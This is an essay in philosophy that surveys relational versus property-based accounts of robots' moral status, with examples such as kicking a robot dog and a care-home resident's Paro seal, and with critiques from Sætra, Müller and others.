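# Relational approaches in robot ethics: the eco-relational critique and how far moral status should extend

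## What would it mean for a robot to have moral status?

Robot ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how people should design, use and treat robots. Most of its questions concern what robots may do to people, but philosophers also ask what people may owe to robots. That question centers on moral status, also called moral standing. An entity with moral status matters morally for its own sake, so a person who mistreats it wrongs it.

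On the most common view, an entity has moral status because of its own properties, such as a capacity to feel pain. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) defend the alternative view that moral status depends on an entity's relations to others. In 2024 the philosopher Anna Puzio objected that this alternative was not relational enough. She proposed an "eco-relational" approach, in which ethical concepts such as agency and responsibility include relations with non-humans from the start. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker replied that Puzio's view unsettles responsibility in ethics and law, and the political scientist Joshua Gellers that it was not ecological enough.

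The debate is mainly about social robots, which engineers build to interact with people in interpersonal ways. A robot vacuum cleaner can steer around furniture, but it is not designed for company. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to touch in a way that some people find soothing. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, mention that people in Japan held funerals for older models of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, when updates for them ran out. Such attachment helps to explain why the question of moral status comes up for robot dogs and not for toasters, but it does not show that a robot has moral status.

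### Status, agency and legal personhood

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that an entity has moral status if there are moral reasons, for its own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can take this to mean that the entity's welfare must be included in the total. Other philosophers add that we owe it to the entity to respect these reasons, so someone who ignores them without justification does wrong and also wrongs the entity.

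An entity's moral status gives reasons to every moral agent, whatever that agent's relationship to the entity. A parent, for example, has at least two reasons not to kill his child. One comes from the child's moral status and applies equally to a stranger or an intelligent Martian. The other comes from being the child's parent and applies only to the parent. Anyone who wants to derive moral status from relationships therefore needs to explain how a relationship can give reasons to those outside it, because an ordinary relationship gives special reasons only to the people in it.

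Some philosophers also think moral status comes in degrees. On their view, a dog may have some moral status and an adult human full moral status, while a fingernail has none, so clipping it needs no justification. A robot could therefore have some moral status, but less than a person has.

A moral patient is an entity that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong and be held responsible for it. Most adults are both, while infants are only patients. On the usual view, as Gunkel describes it, machines are neither, so people are responsible for what machines do and have no duties to them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds instead that robots can be moral agents but not moral patients.

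Legal personhood is distinct from moral status. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) describes the orthodox view that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, or can hold them. Companies are legal persons, and so are infants, although others must administer their rights. Dogs are not legal persons in typical Western legal systems, even where animal welfare laws protect them from some kinds of cruelty. A legislature can thus make something a legal person without settling whether it has moral status. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, in 2017, but this did not make it any clearer whether anyone could wrong Sophia.

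### Kicking a robot dog

If a man in a foul mood kicks his neighbour's robot dog down the stairs, one might blame him for several reasons, which are easy to confuse.

A man who kicks his neighbour's social robot has, most obviously, damaged something that the neighbour owns and may be fond of. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whose position Nyholm et al. summarise, holds that the man can wrong the neighbour but can no more wrong the robot than he could a pencil or a toaster.

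The man may also have damaged his own character. Immanuel Kant made this argument about real dogs. Kant thought that only rationally autonomous beings have moral status, so a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work breaks no duty to the dog. But he does blunt feelings that he needs in his dealings with people. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the version that several ethicists of technology have applied to "sentient-like" robots, meaning robots that look and behave like beings that can feel:

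1. People who make a habit of mistreating sentient-like robots become more likely to mistreat other people.
2. We should not do what makes us more likely to mistreat other people.
3. So we should not mistreat sentient-like robots.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which is an empirical claim. There is decent evidence for half of it, that people react morally to the mistreatment of robots even when they know the robots are machines. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, and many viewers expressed discomfort or anger. Kate Darling, a researcher on human–robot interaction, ran workshops in which groups played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes. When she later told them to destroy the dinosaurs, everyone refused. These were not controlled experiments. The other half of the claim is that people who suppress such reactions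 become crueller to other people, and Flattery knew of no study that showed this. The closest comparison is research on violent video games, which has mixed findings.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that cruelty to a robot dog can reflect badly on a person because of what the act represents, whether or not it affects how they behave later. Oddly, he also thinks that treating a robot well cannot reflect well on anybody.

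The man may also have wronged the robot dog. Jecker thinks that people can wrong robots. *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, a University of Washington article about her work, opens with a similar example of a robotic pet on the stairs. She accepts that such robots may lack consciousness, but suggests that human relationships with them might be highly valuable, and that this may itself justify treating the robots with respect. It is debatable whether this is a reason to respect robots for their own sake, since the relationship is what has value.

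One can separate these complaints by changing the case. If the robot belongs to the kicker, nobody else cares about it, and he is about to leave for a desert island where he will have nobody to mistreat, then the complaint about the owner disappears, and so does the worry about future cruelty to people. Sparrow could still say that the kick reflects badly on the kicker. Any complaint that remains after that can only be on behalf of the robot.

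The owner's loss and the kicker's character are *indirect* reasons to treat the robot well, because they are for somebody else's sake. Only a *direct* reason, one for the robot's own sake, amounts to moral status. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a good reason to treat something *as if* it had moral status does not give it that status. Someone who agrees with Müller about robots could therefore still support a ban on abusing them in public, if the evidence for Flattery's first premise improved.

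### The properties approach

How would one establish that there is a direct reason? Coeckelbergh, in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), set out the usual procedure as an argument in three steps and named it the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh repeat it:

1. Having a certain property, P, is sufficient for having a certain moral status, S.
2. The entity in question, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

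The first step is a moral claim, the second is a claim about what E is like, and the conclusion follows whatever P is. But the argument can only show that an entity has moral status. If P is merely sufficient, an entity without P may have moral status on some other ground, so showing that an entity *lacks* status requires the stronger premise that P is also necessary.

If P is sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences of pleasure and pain, then dogs have moral status because they are sentient. Kant instead took P to be rational autonomy. He considered it necessary for moral status and thought that dogs lacked it, so for him dogs had no moral status. He and a modern defender of animals could agree completely about what dogs feel and still disagree about what we owe them.

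If sentience is necessary for moral status, a river has none because it feels nothing, and our reasons not to poison it come from the fish and the people downstream. The claim that sentience is merely sufficient does not settle whether the river has moral status. To include the river by this method, one would have to defend a different P, perhaps being an ecosystem, and explain why that property should matter morally.

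For a social robot, the difficulty is in the second step. Nyholm et al. reported in 2023 that most authors doubted that the robots of the time had morally relevant properties such as sentience or rationality, although some thought engineers could one day build robots that had them. The first step is less disputed. As Flattery points out, people who disagree about whether any robot will ever be sentient can still agree that a sentient robot would have a good claim to rights.

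### Two doubts about properties

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh raise a doubt about each premise. They first ask how we know that P is the right property. Besides autonomy and sentience, philosophers have proposed self-awareness, the capacity to care and many others, and the case of human infants shows how hard it is to choose. If full moral status requires sophisticated thought, infants do not have it. If the potential for sophisticated thought is enough, infants have full status, but so do early fetuses, while people with severe and permanent cognitive impairments may still lack it. Most people believe that infants and people with such impairments have full moral status and that most animals do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, no existing theory fully accounts for this combination.

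Another concern is that humans chose the criteria for moral status and rank highest by them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that people have used properties such as rationality to justify abusing those they regarded as less than human.

The second doubt is how we know that E has P. Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly. We infer that a dog is in pain from its behaviour and its biological similarity to us. Robots lack that similarity, and their behaviour is poor evidence because designers often build social robots to evoke the responses people have to one another. Text can mislead in the same way. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, declared that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and some commentators thought his transcripts showed only how easily such systems could confuse users.

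John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we should give it moral consideration, whether or not we can establish that it has an inner life. Carissa Véliz, by contrast, calls machines without consciousness or feelings "moral zombies" and denies that they can be moral patients, however they behave. Flattery reads Danaher as still accepting the properties approach's claim that properties ground moral status, and as disagreeing only about what should count as good enough evidence of those properties.

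Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take the two doubts as a reason to look for moral status in the relation between an entity and those who encounter it. The doubts do not require this step, because they concern what we can know, and a fact we do not know can still matter a great deal.

### Why pain matters whoever notices it

The best case for the properties approach starts from this last point. If a stray dog is lying in a locked shed with a broken leg, and nobody owns it or knows it is there, something bad is still happening. The properties approach explains this simply. The dog is in pain, and pain is bad for whoever feels it. If the whole village then found out and did not care, the dog's relations with humans would be about as bad as they could be, but its pain would matter just as much as before. Flattery has this in mind when describing moral status, on this view, as objective rather than socially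 constructed.

The properties approach also allows us to say that a society has made a mistake. People have at various times denied moral status, or full moral status, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. A defender of the approach can say that these people could suffer and reason all along, and that those who excluded them were wrong about the facts or ignored those facts. This weakens the complaint that properties have been used to exclude people. They have, but one of the best replies to a false claim that some group cannot feel or think has been to show that it can.

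Even the second doubt partly supports the view that moral status depends on properties. If it made no moral difference whether a robot could feel pain, there would be little reason to worry about being unable to find out.

The properties approach is strongest when it appeals to pain. That appeal doesn't support moral status for the river, and it supports moral status for a robot only if the robot is sentient. However, someone can accept everything in the story of the shed and still think that some things matter for other reasons.

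### What the dispute turns on

Participants in the dispute over relational robot ethics disagree on three questions. The first is whether an entity's moral status depends on its properties, its relations, or some combination of the two. The second is how far moral status extends, and in particular whether an argument for including robots also supports including rivers, or vice versa. The third is who is responsible for harm that a robot helps cause.

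The last question is about moral agents, while the other two are about moral patients. Nyholm et al. describe a case that shows why it is relevant here. A care robot gives an elderly woman bad advice on what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. Her family complains to the company, which points to small print saying that customers use the robot at their own risk. If the robot is only a tool, the family can at least insist that some human or company must answer for what happened. If humans and robots share agency, as Puzio's approach suggests they sometimes do, it is harder to say whom the family should blame.

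## How does the relational approach decide who counts?

On the properties approach, we find out what an entity is like and then work out how to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think this has things backwards. On their account, it goes more like this:

1. We meet something in a relation to us, for example as a pet, a patient, a tool or a meal.
2. We respond to it, and our response already treats it as someone who matters or as something that does not.
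3. We then "find" in it the properties that seem to justify our response.

On the relational approach, what we take something to be depends on how we have already decided to treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe this as reversing the usual direction between "is" and "ought", because moral philosophers normally derive how we ought to treat something from what it is. For example, someone who lives with a dog feeds it, talks to it and decides not to hurt it without first studying its neurology. If a visitor asks why the dog matters, she may answer, correctly, that it can feel pain, but that is not how she came to care about it.

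The order matters more when people leave others out. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel borrow an example from the conservationist Aldo Leopold, in which Odysseus returns from Troy and hangs a dozen slave girls he suspects of misbehaving. Leopold argued that this raised no question of right or wrong at the time, because the girls were property. They had that status without anyone first finding that they lacked reason or feeling, and any theory about their defects could come later.

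### Psychology and justification

The reversal combines a claim about how people come to treat others as mattering with a claim about what makes such treatment right.

The psychological claim is plausible. In a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, the philosopher Sven Nyholm grants that Gunkel is "probably right" that we do not usually start from neutral descriptions of others, though Nyholm thinks that properties still help to determine how we should treat them. The way people treat animals also fits the claim. Many people eat pigs and keep dogs as pets, although both can feel pain, and biology does little to explain the difference in treatment.

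How people treat robots is another, stranger kind of evidence. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, describes people who play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, or look after Paro, a robot seal. They stroke the robot, make sure it does not fall, and talk to it as people talk to babies or pets, though they usually know very well that it is a machine. Coeckelbergh complains that the properties approach can only dismiss this behaviour as childish or ignorant. This is a little unfair, since a defender of that approach can reply that designers build such robots to evoke the behaviour, and that people also cry at films they know are only films. But he is right that calling the behaviour a mistake does not explain why sensible people keep doing it.

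The robot cases support only part of the reversal, though. The owners respond first, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would expect, but many never get to step 3. They keep cuddling the seal while still saying that it is a machine. The history of slavery is better evidence that people look for properties afterwards to defend what they already do.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also make a more ambitious claim about justification, that the roles robots occupy in society not only do but *should* determine their moral and legal standing. This does not follow from the psychology. A judge may have a hunch about who ought to win a case before looking up the law, but we still assess the ruling by whether the law supports it. Similarly, the dog's owner may have cared about the dog before she thought about its pain, even though the pain is what makes her right to care.

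Two ideas in their work could close this gap. One comes from Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. If so, we have no independent standard for deciding who counts, because any property we cite is already a property as it appears to us in some relation. This argument relies heavily on Kant, and his claim doesn't prevent us from finding out which properties things have. Vets, for example, can find out whether an animal's leg is broken even though they too know the leg only as it appears to them.

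The other idea comes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person places us under an obligation before we know anything about them. On this view, our response is more than a hunch and needs no further justification. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reach their joint position in rather different ways, with Coeckelbergh relying more on appearance and Gunkel more on the encounter.

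### Coeckelbergh on how things come to matter

In *Robot rights?*, Coeckelbergh (2010) started from the practical problem that most robots, then and in the near future, would not meet the demanding criteria of utilitarian theories or of deontological theories, which center on duties and rights. He still wanted a way to give some consideration to some social robots, and proposed basing it on social relations.

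Coeckelbergh still considered properties, but as what he called "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social context. If a robot seal seems to enjoy being stroked, its apparent enjoyment can matter, whether or not the seal feels pleasure. There is therefore little point in asking what we owe robots in general. Even if a factory robot arm and a companion robot in a living room were equally intelligent, Coeckelbergh would distinguish them by their place in people's lives.

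In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argues that how something appears to us depends on conditions already in place before anyone ascribes moral status to it. He discusses linguistic, social and cultural, bodily, technological, religious, and historical and spatial conditions. A farmer who calls animals "livestock" has begun to answer the question of their moral status before raising it, and so has a family that names its pig and lets it into the kitchen.

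In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of Coeckelbergh's book, Gunkel (2013) calls the book's approach relational, phenomenological and transcendental. It is relational because it treats moral status as arising between entities rather than within any one of them. It is phenomenological because it deals with how entities appear in experience. "Transcendental" is Kant's term for an inquiry into what must already hold for something to be possible. Coeckelbergh accordingly asks what must be the case for an entity to *appear* as having moral status, instead of asking what moral status is.

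That last step limits what the book claims. Coeckelbergh wants to keep the discussion of status open, and he does not offer relations as a better description of moral reality. If he did, an expert could announce that a robot stands in relation R and therefore has status S, which would be the properties approach again with R in place of P. Coeckelbergh worries that relations would then become "yet another abstraction". He does say that some ways of seeing an entity may be better than others, but he thinks we have to judge this in particular situations, and he supplies no general test.

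It also follows that people cannot simply choose how a robot appears to them. Coeckelbergh uses Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for the shared habits of speech and action within which people meet robots. He thinks modern Western culture, with its sharp division between humans and machines, makes it hard to see a robot as more than a thing. He has looked for alternatives in other traditions, including the African philosophy of Ubuntu. On his view, moral thinking about robots will change only if the way people live and talk with them changes.

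This helps to explain how a relation could give reasons to those outside it, as moral status does. Coeckelbergh means much more by "relation" than a personal tie. A stranger who has never met a particular dog still shares the language and customs that make dogs matter in her society, so she too has reasons not to hurt it. The intelligent Martian shares none of this, and it is unclear what reason it would have not to hurt the dog.

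### Creating status with words

In 2023 Coeckelbergh gave language a larger role. As he and Gunkel summarise his view, language helps to create moral status through "moral status declarations". The idea comes from the philosophy of speech acts. When a registrar pronounces two people married, her words create the marriage. A banknote is money because people collectively accept it as money. Coeckelbergh thinks that declarations of human rights work in a comparable way, and that the rights remain a social reality only if people keep repeating the declarations and acting on them.

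Coeckelbergh distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this view. On the weak version, declarations explain how a society comes to treat something as having moral status, but they don't settle whether it really has that status. On the strong version, moral status is a social fact established by such declarations, so there is no further question to settle. These versions correspond to the two halves of the reversal, psychology and justification. He suspects that anyone who accepts the weak version will move towards the strong one, because a speaker who insists that all humans *really* have rights is also using words to change how others behave.

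That is true of the speaker, but it does not make the strong version correct. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer is also trying to change the patient's behaviour, but the claim is still true.

*Is Moral Status Done with Words?*, a reply to Coeckelbergh, raises a different objection, that individual declarations of moral status are likely to fail because they do not fit the conventions of moral discourse. A wedding works because everybody recognises who may conduct it and which words count, but nobody holds a comparable office for moral status. Someone who declares that his vacuum cleaner has moral status has not given it any. Coeckelbergh can accept this much, since he agrees that declarations have little effect when they make no sense to the community that hears them. It is harder for him to explain disagreement. If one person says that lobsters matter and another denies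 it, each seems to think the other is wrong, which would be odd if both were only trying to create a new fact.

### Gunkel and the face of the other

Levinas held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what there is. When I face another person, they call on me to respond, and my responsibility begins there, before I classify them or check what I owe to things of that class. By "face" Levinas chiefly meant the way another person's presence interrupts my preoccupation with myself, rather than eyes and a mouth.

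Levinas reserved this kind of relation for human beings. Gunkel's main innovation is to open it to others, including animals and machines. Gunkel's one complaint about Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations* was that it left out Levinas, even though its claim that relations come before the things related is so close to Levinas's own. Coeckelbergh took up the suggestion but, like Gunkel, dropped the restriction to humans. He also thought Levinas paid too much attention to the two individuals facing each other and too little to the language, technology and social arrangements around them.

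Coeckelbergh and Gunkel first worked this out together for animals, in *Facing Animals* (2014). They criticise the philosophers Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who both defend animals on the basis of properties. Singer appeals to the capacity to suffer, and Regan to being the "subject of a life", which is roughly having beliefs, desires and a welfare of one's own. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to ask under what conditions an entity becomes a moral subject, and what conditions prevent this, rather than what properties it has. Industrial farming, for example, defines animals as raw material for food and clothing, and so turns a "who" into a "what".

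Singer has a simpler objection to industrial farming, which is that the animals suffer. The relational account gives no better reason to stop, but it better explains why so many people who know about the suffering still eat the animals. They have never encountered a pig face to face, and packaging helps keep the animal out of sight.

Gunkel develops his work on machines over three books. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he argued that machines are more than another group that moral philosophers have left out, because calling something a machine has been a way of saying that it does not count. He traces this to Descartes, who drew a line between the human soul on one side and animals, machines and the human body on the other. If Gunkel is right, "it's only a machine" is a weaker argument against including robots than it sounds, because calling them machines already assumes that they don't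 count.

In *Robot Rights* (2018) and *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel argues that the standing of robots should depend on the roles they play in society. The later book also attacks the division between persons and things, which he regards as the main organising principle of Western moral and legal philosophy. Anyone who accepts this division must class a social robot as either a person or a thing, and Gunkel wants to remove that choice rather than reclassify robots as persons.

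None of this shows that any robot has a face in Levinas's sense. Gunkel objects to excluding robots in advance, which leaves open whether any robot should ever count. Coeckelbergh says the question at stake is whether robots can appear as others. He doubts that they can, but thinks there may be room for moral experiences between "mere machine" and "other".

It would help to know how to tell whether something has a face. If it has one whenever somebody experiences it as having one, then a skilled designer can give a robot a face, as the makers of a robot that looks like a baby seal have presumably tried to do. Otherwise, Gunkel must also explain what separates a genuine appeal from a well-made imitation. The obvious answer is that somebody is making the genuine appeal, but that would bring back the question about the robot's inner life.

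### A resident and her robot seal

Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers need stories about particular encounters at least as much as abstract arguments. He takes the point from Donna Haraway, a theorist of relations between humans and other species. The philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote about standing naked in front of his cat, and insisted that he meant a real cat, not a symbol. Haraway complained that he still ended up writing about his own nakedness and the Western canon. She thought that he must have known how to greet the cat each morning, but that he let none of this knowledge into his philosophy. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) similarly recommends both artistic and philosophical work to understand people's empathy with robots.

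Coeckelbergh's example is an elderly person with a Paro, a robot seal. To add detail, suppose a woman in a care home has had her Paro for a year. She strokes it, talks to it as if it were a baby and worries when it is out of the room. A new manager wants to take it away because it is expensive to maintain.

On the properties approach, the manager should decide the seal's moral status by asking only whether it can feel anything. It almost certainly cannot, so taking it away cannot wrong the seal, although it may well wrong the resident.

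On Coeckelbergh's approach, the manager would need to know much more:

- The resident's experience counts, including what she does with the seal and what she takes it to be. Coeckelbergh treats this as a kind of knowledge, even though much of it is tacit and she might struggle to put it into words.
- Other people in the home matter too, because they may encourage the relation or condemn it.
- The words that people use are relevant. Staff who say "he" have made a different place for the seal from staff who say "the machine".
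- So are the seal's history and situation, such as how it came to the resident and where it lives.
- In the background are the technology that makes the seal responsive and a culture, including its religion, that makes some attitudes to it easier than others.

What happens inside the seal matters only to the extent that it affects how the seal appears. The manager should also talk to the people who design and use such robots, whose knowledge Coeckelbergh sees no reason to discount in advance.

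This is good advice for a manager. She might find that the seal gets the resident talking to her neighbours, or that it has replaced visits from her family. She wouldn't learn either of these things by asking only whether the seal was sentient.

But this advice is not obviously about moral status. If the resident is already attached to her Paro, Coeckelbergh himself thinks we should discuss the relation and not the robot's "moral standing". So we still do not know whether a manager who throws the seal into a skip wrongs *it*. In later work, he gives respect for a patient's feelings as a reason not to hit a care robot that comforts them. That reason is indirect, and Müller could accept it without granting that anyone can wrong a robot.

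Suppose also that the man in the next room cannot stand the seal and calls it "that thing". The seal appears as a companion in one room and as a machine in the other. Coeckelbergh accepts that an entity can appear in several ways and that none of them is automatically correct. He would probably refuse to say that the seal has moral status in her room and loses it in the corridor, since this treats status as a property of the seal itself. But the staff still have to decide what to do with the seal when the resident dies. The relational approach gives them a list of facts to collect, but little help in deciding between people for whom those facts support different conclusions.

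### The claimed strengths

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh defend their approach as flexible, inclusive and resistant to hierarchy.

The relational approach is flexible: what we owe to something can depend on the situation and can change with technology and social norms. This seems right for the care home, where it would be strange to treat the resident's seal exactly like an identical one still in its box. The properties approach can explain the difference only by appeal to the resident. But if status grows with a relation, it can presumably also shrink when people lose interest, which is one source of the charge that the relational approach is relativist.

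Inclusion is the most attractive of the three. Mountains, rivers and forests lack the properties that philosophers usually propose as grounds for moral status, so Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that environmental ethics had to be relational from the start. They contrast their approach with that of Jeff Sebo, who argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that an AI system may have moral status because it may be sentient. Sebo's argument could support moral status for a robot but would do little to support it for a river, while a relational argument could in principle support it for both. But the relational argument only allows us to include the river and doesn't require us to. A town that has only ever used its river as a drain also has a relation to it, and defenders of the approach have to explain why that relation is the wrong one.

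Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hope that mutual recognition can replace the hierarchies that powerful groups impose on others. They also think their approach works as a mirror, because it directs attention to the people who grant moral status and how they do it. For example, it leads us to ask who gave Odysseus the authority to decide the slave girls' status. This seems to me the best feature of the approach, or at least the one hardest to get from a list of properties.

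Slavery is also a relation, so objecting to it requires a standard for good relations. Mutual recognition would be a reasonable standard among human beings, but a river cannot recognise anybody, and a robot seal probably cannot either.

### Ranking relations

Partly because of gaps like these, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) object in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that existing relational approaches "remain philosophical positions without operational specification". They agree with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh that we should not wait for proof of consciousness before asking what we owe. But they want a framework that a regulator could use, so they propose RELATE, which sorts interactions between people and AI systems into four tiers.

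| Tier | Typical systems | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | Calculators, search engines | Designers have the ordinary duties of people who make products |
| 1: instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms, code assistants | Users should know that the system adapts to them, and how |
| 2: affective relation | Chatbots that remember users and adapt to their emotions | Designers answer for the bonds that their choices encourage |
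| 3: deep relational bond | Chatbots sold as companions, such as Replika | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Google rejected Lemoine's claim that its LaMDA model was sentient, but Pasandi and Pasandi think both sides were asking the wrong question. They place Lemoine's conversations in Tier 2 and ask which design choices made his conviction likely, such as the model's ability to keep to a topic and match his tone. They argue that an assessment during development would have revealed this risk.

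Coeckelbergh would probably find the scheme too tidy. A system's tier depends largely on its "relational capabilities", meaning its capacity to reflect, connect, respond adaptively and sustain engagement. Pasandi and Pasandi do not require inner experience behind these capabilities, but the capabilities are still features of the system, so the scheme is closer to the properties approach than they suggest. This also makes it easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot stores memories of its users but would struggle to assess a form of life. The robot seal fits the scheme awkwardly, since people use it for company but it has none of the conversational abilities that the tiers mostly describe.

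Pasandi and Pasandi justify Tier 3 by the imbalance of power between a system designed to produce attachment and a user who experiences the attachment as real. This is a good reason to protect the user but no reason to think that the chatbot matters for its own sake, so a law against exploiting lonely people might address most of the concern.

The framework does add one thing missing from the care home scene. Under its final principle, "ecological accountability", any consideration we give to an AI system must take into account the energy, water and minerals the system consumes. A resident who strokes her seal also has a distant relation to the people and places that supplied its materials, though she will never see them.

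## Can relations settle moral status without properties or human preference?

The relational approach does not base a robot seal's moral status on what the seal is like inside. Critics suspect that this status still depends either on the seal's properties, because they explain why people relate to it as they do, or on human preference, so that the seal counts only because people like it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject both explanations.

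### Do properties come back in?

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, calls the relational approach a "camouflaged" version of the properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. People talk to Paro because it moves and responds to touch, and engineers gave it those features so that people would. Sætra expects that someone who ignores species and goes only by how he relates to others will often give moral standing to exactly the same entities as before, since he relates best to those with human properties.

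Sætra also asks which relations should count. If only actual relationships matter, a woman who has grown close to one Paro has responsibilities to that Paro but none to the others from the same factory. If it is enough that people *can* form such relationships with Paros, then every Paro counts, but it counts because of a property, its capacity to attract people.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties. In their view, people find properties in an entity after they have already responded to it. They also reverse Sætra's phrase, suggesting that the properties approach has always been a camouflaged relational approach, because its defenders mistake an effect of living with others for the cause.

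Sætra's objection is weaker than it looks. It concerns what causes our relations, and a relational theorist can accept all of Sætra's claims about those causes. A man might never have married his wife if he hadn't first noticed her laugh. It doesn't follow that his duties to her rest on her laugh or lapse if she stops laughing. Similarly, Paro's responses may explain why a resident became attached to it without being the reason, if there is one, why she should treat it well.

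Sven Nyholm's version of the objection, from his book *Humans and Robots* (2020), is harder to answer. He grants that, psychologically, people relate first and find the properties afterwards, but he still thinks that mental properties help determine which treatment is *appropriate*. Replying that people find the properties afterwards only repeats what he has granted. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also appeal to Kant again and conclude that it is "just as likely" that relations come first, which at best leaves the two positions equally supported.

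We can test the reply by keeping the relation the same and changing the property. Suppose two residents have robot seals that look and behave exactly alike, but an engineer has secretly given one of them the capacity to feel pain. Brushing its fur hurts it, though it goes on making the same contented noises. Both residents love their seals and brush them every day. The relations seem to be the same, and the seals appear to the residents to have the same properties. If the engineer confesses, the owner of the sentient seal will presumably resolve to stop and also be horrified by what she has already done.

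A relational theorist could say that the new knowledge changes how we see the old relation. But the new knowledge is of a fact about the seal that was true all along, even though it played no part in how anyone responded. This is good evidence that at least one property matters in its own right.

A similar problem arises for machines that nobody meets. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots*, a 2026 chapter, defends basing moral status on properties such as rationality, autonomy and self-awareness, and objects that the relational approach excludes nonsocial AI. If a self-aware program ran a warehouse and never dealt with anyone, its relations with humans would be a poor guide to whether it mattered morally.

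This supports a mixed view, on which both relations and properties can ground moral claims. Joshua Gellers holds something like this view, as Sætra reads him, and accepts that it brings back some of the old problems with properties. Abootaleb Safdari calls Coeckelbergh's version of relationalism "superficial" and also suspects that it slips back into the properties approach, but he responds with a different form of relationalism.

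### Are humans still in charge?

Sætra's complaint about human-centredness depends on distinguishing two kinds of anthropocentrism. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans matter morally, or that they matter much more than anything else. Axiological anthropocentrism is the view that humans are the source of value, so other things matter to the extent that humans value them. Someone who rejects the first view and accepts the second might think that whales, rivers and robots all count, but only because people care about them. Sætra thinks relational theorists end up holding this position, and calls it "neo-anthropocentrism".

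Gunkel had made much the same objection to someone else's earlier proposal for protecting robots, complaining that it still depended on how "we" see things. Sætra replies that this is just as true of a robot's face, since a human has to perceive it. He also finds the relations in this literature oddly one-sided. Writers on animal ethics who appeal to relationships consider mutuality essential, whereas a relationship with Paro does not require anything to happen in Paro.

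Gunkel objected that humans write the criteria for being a person and then act as "both judge and jury" on who meets them. *Thinking unwise* (Barrow, 2022) borrows this image to argue that relational theorists discard the criteria but keep humans as judge and jury. A person decides whether to invite a robot into her home, which largely determines what relationship they will have, and then she assesses whether the relationship is good enough for the robot to count. Coeckelbergh, whom Barrow quotes, had already observed that Gunkel wants to avoid human domination but "thinks that it is up to us to decide" who has moral standing.

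Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not reply to this charge directly in their 2025 chapter. They list avoiding anthropocentric bias as a strength of their approach, and write that humans "need not be the moral reference point". But Levinas offers them a possible reply. If the other's appeal comes before any decision, the human in the encounter is more like a witness than a judge. Barrow considers a related defence, that relational theorists have to go by a social context independent of them. The context is independent of any individual, but humans still made it.

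Part of the objection is too easy, because humans also have to judge whether dogs feel pain. It matters more whether the judges can be wrong. On the properties approach, we are like a timekeeper at a race, who reports who finished first and may be proved wrong by a photograph. If human responses create moral status, we have the much more important role of a diving panel, which decides the diver's score by awarding it. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, therefore thinks it less speciesist to go by fixed criteria than to let a robot's status depend on "how we humans decide to respond".

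Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could accept the label "anthropocentric". Sætra does not think anthropocentrism is necessarily bad, and he mentions philosophers who hold that any idea of value must come from a human perspective. He grants that relational theorists have left human chauvinism behind, and he recommends that they call their view *weak* anthropocentrism and explain why it is better than the strong kind. This seems sensible, but they would have to give up the claim to have moved beyond anthropocentrism.

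Relational approaches could also count relations that involve no humans, such as those between a river and its fish. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh allow that an entity's interactions with "humans and other beings" might give rise to duties, but they mostly discuss how humans relate to everything else. This is partly why Puzio complains that they are not relational enough.

### A society that agrees to exclude people

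Müller's main worry is that the relational approach lets people make anything they like into a moral patient. He reconstructs the argument for robots and then runs it again with pencils:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards pencils.
3. So pencils have moral status.

Müller likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so the second step is true of him. The conclusion is close to absurd, so he rejects the first step. Adding that he has thought about it and *wants* to feel responsible for pencils doesn't help the argument. His simpler explanation is that stepping on his pencil would be bad because he has moral status and the pencil is his. If we want to say that the pencil has moral status too, that status is only "derived". Sætra offers similar examples, including a child's security blanket and the volleyball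 that keeps a castaway company in the film *Cast Away*.

Müller calls his reconstruction "nasty", and Coeckelbergh would reject its first step. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reply that moral status is a social fact, so it does not depend on what any one person believes or wants. For example, if Müller told his colleagues that his pencils were moral patients, they would think he was joking.

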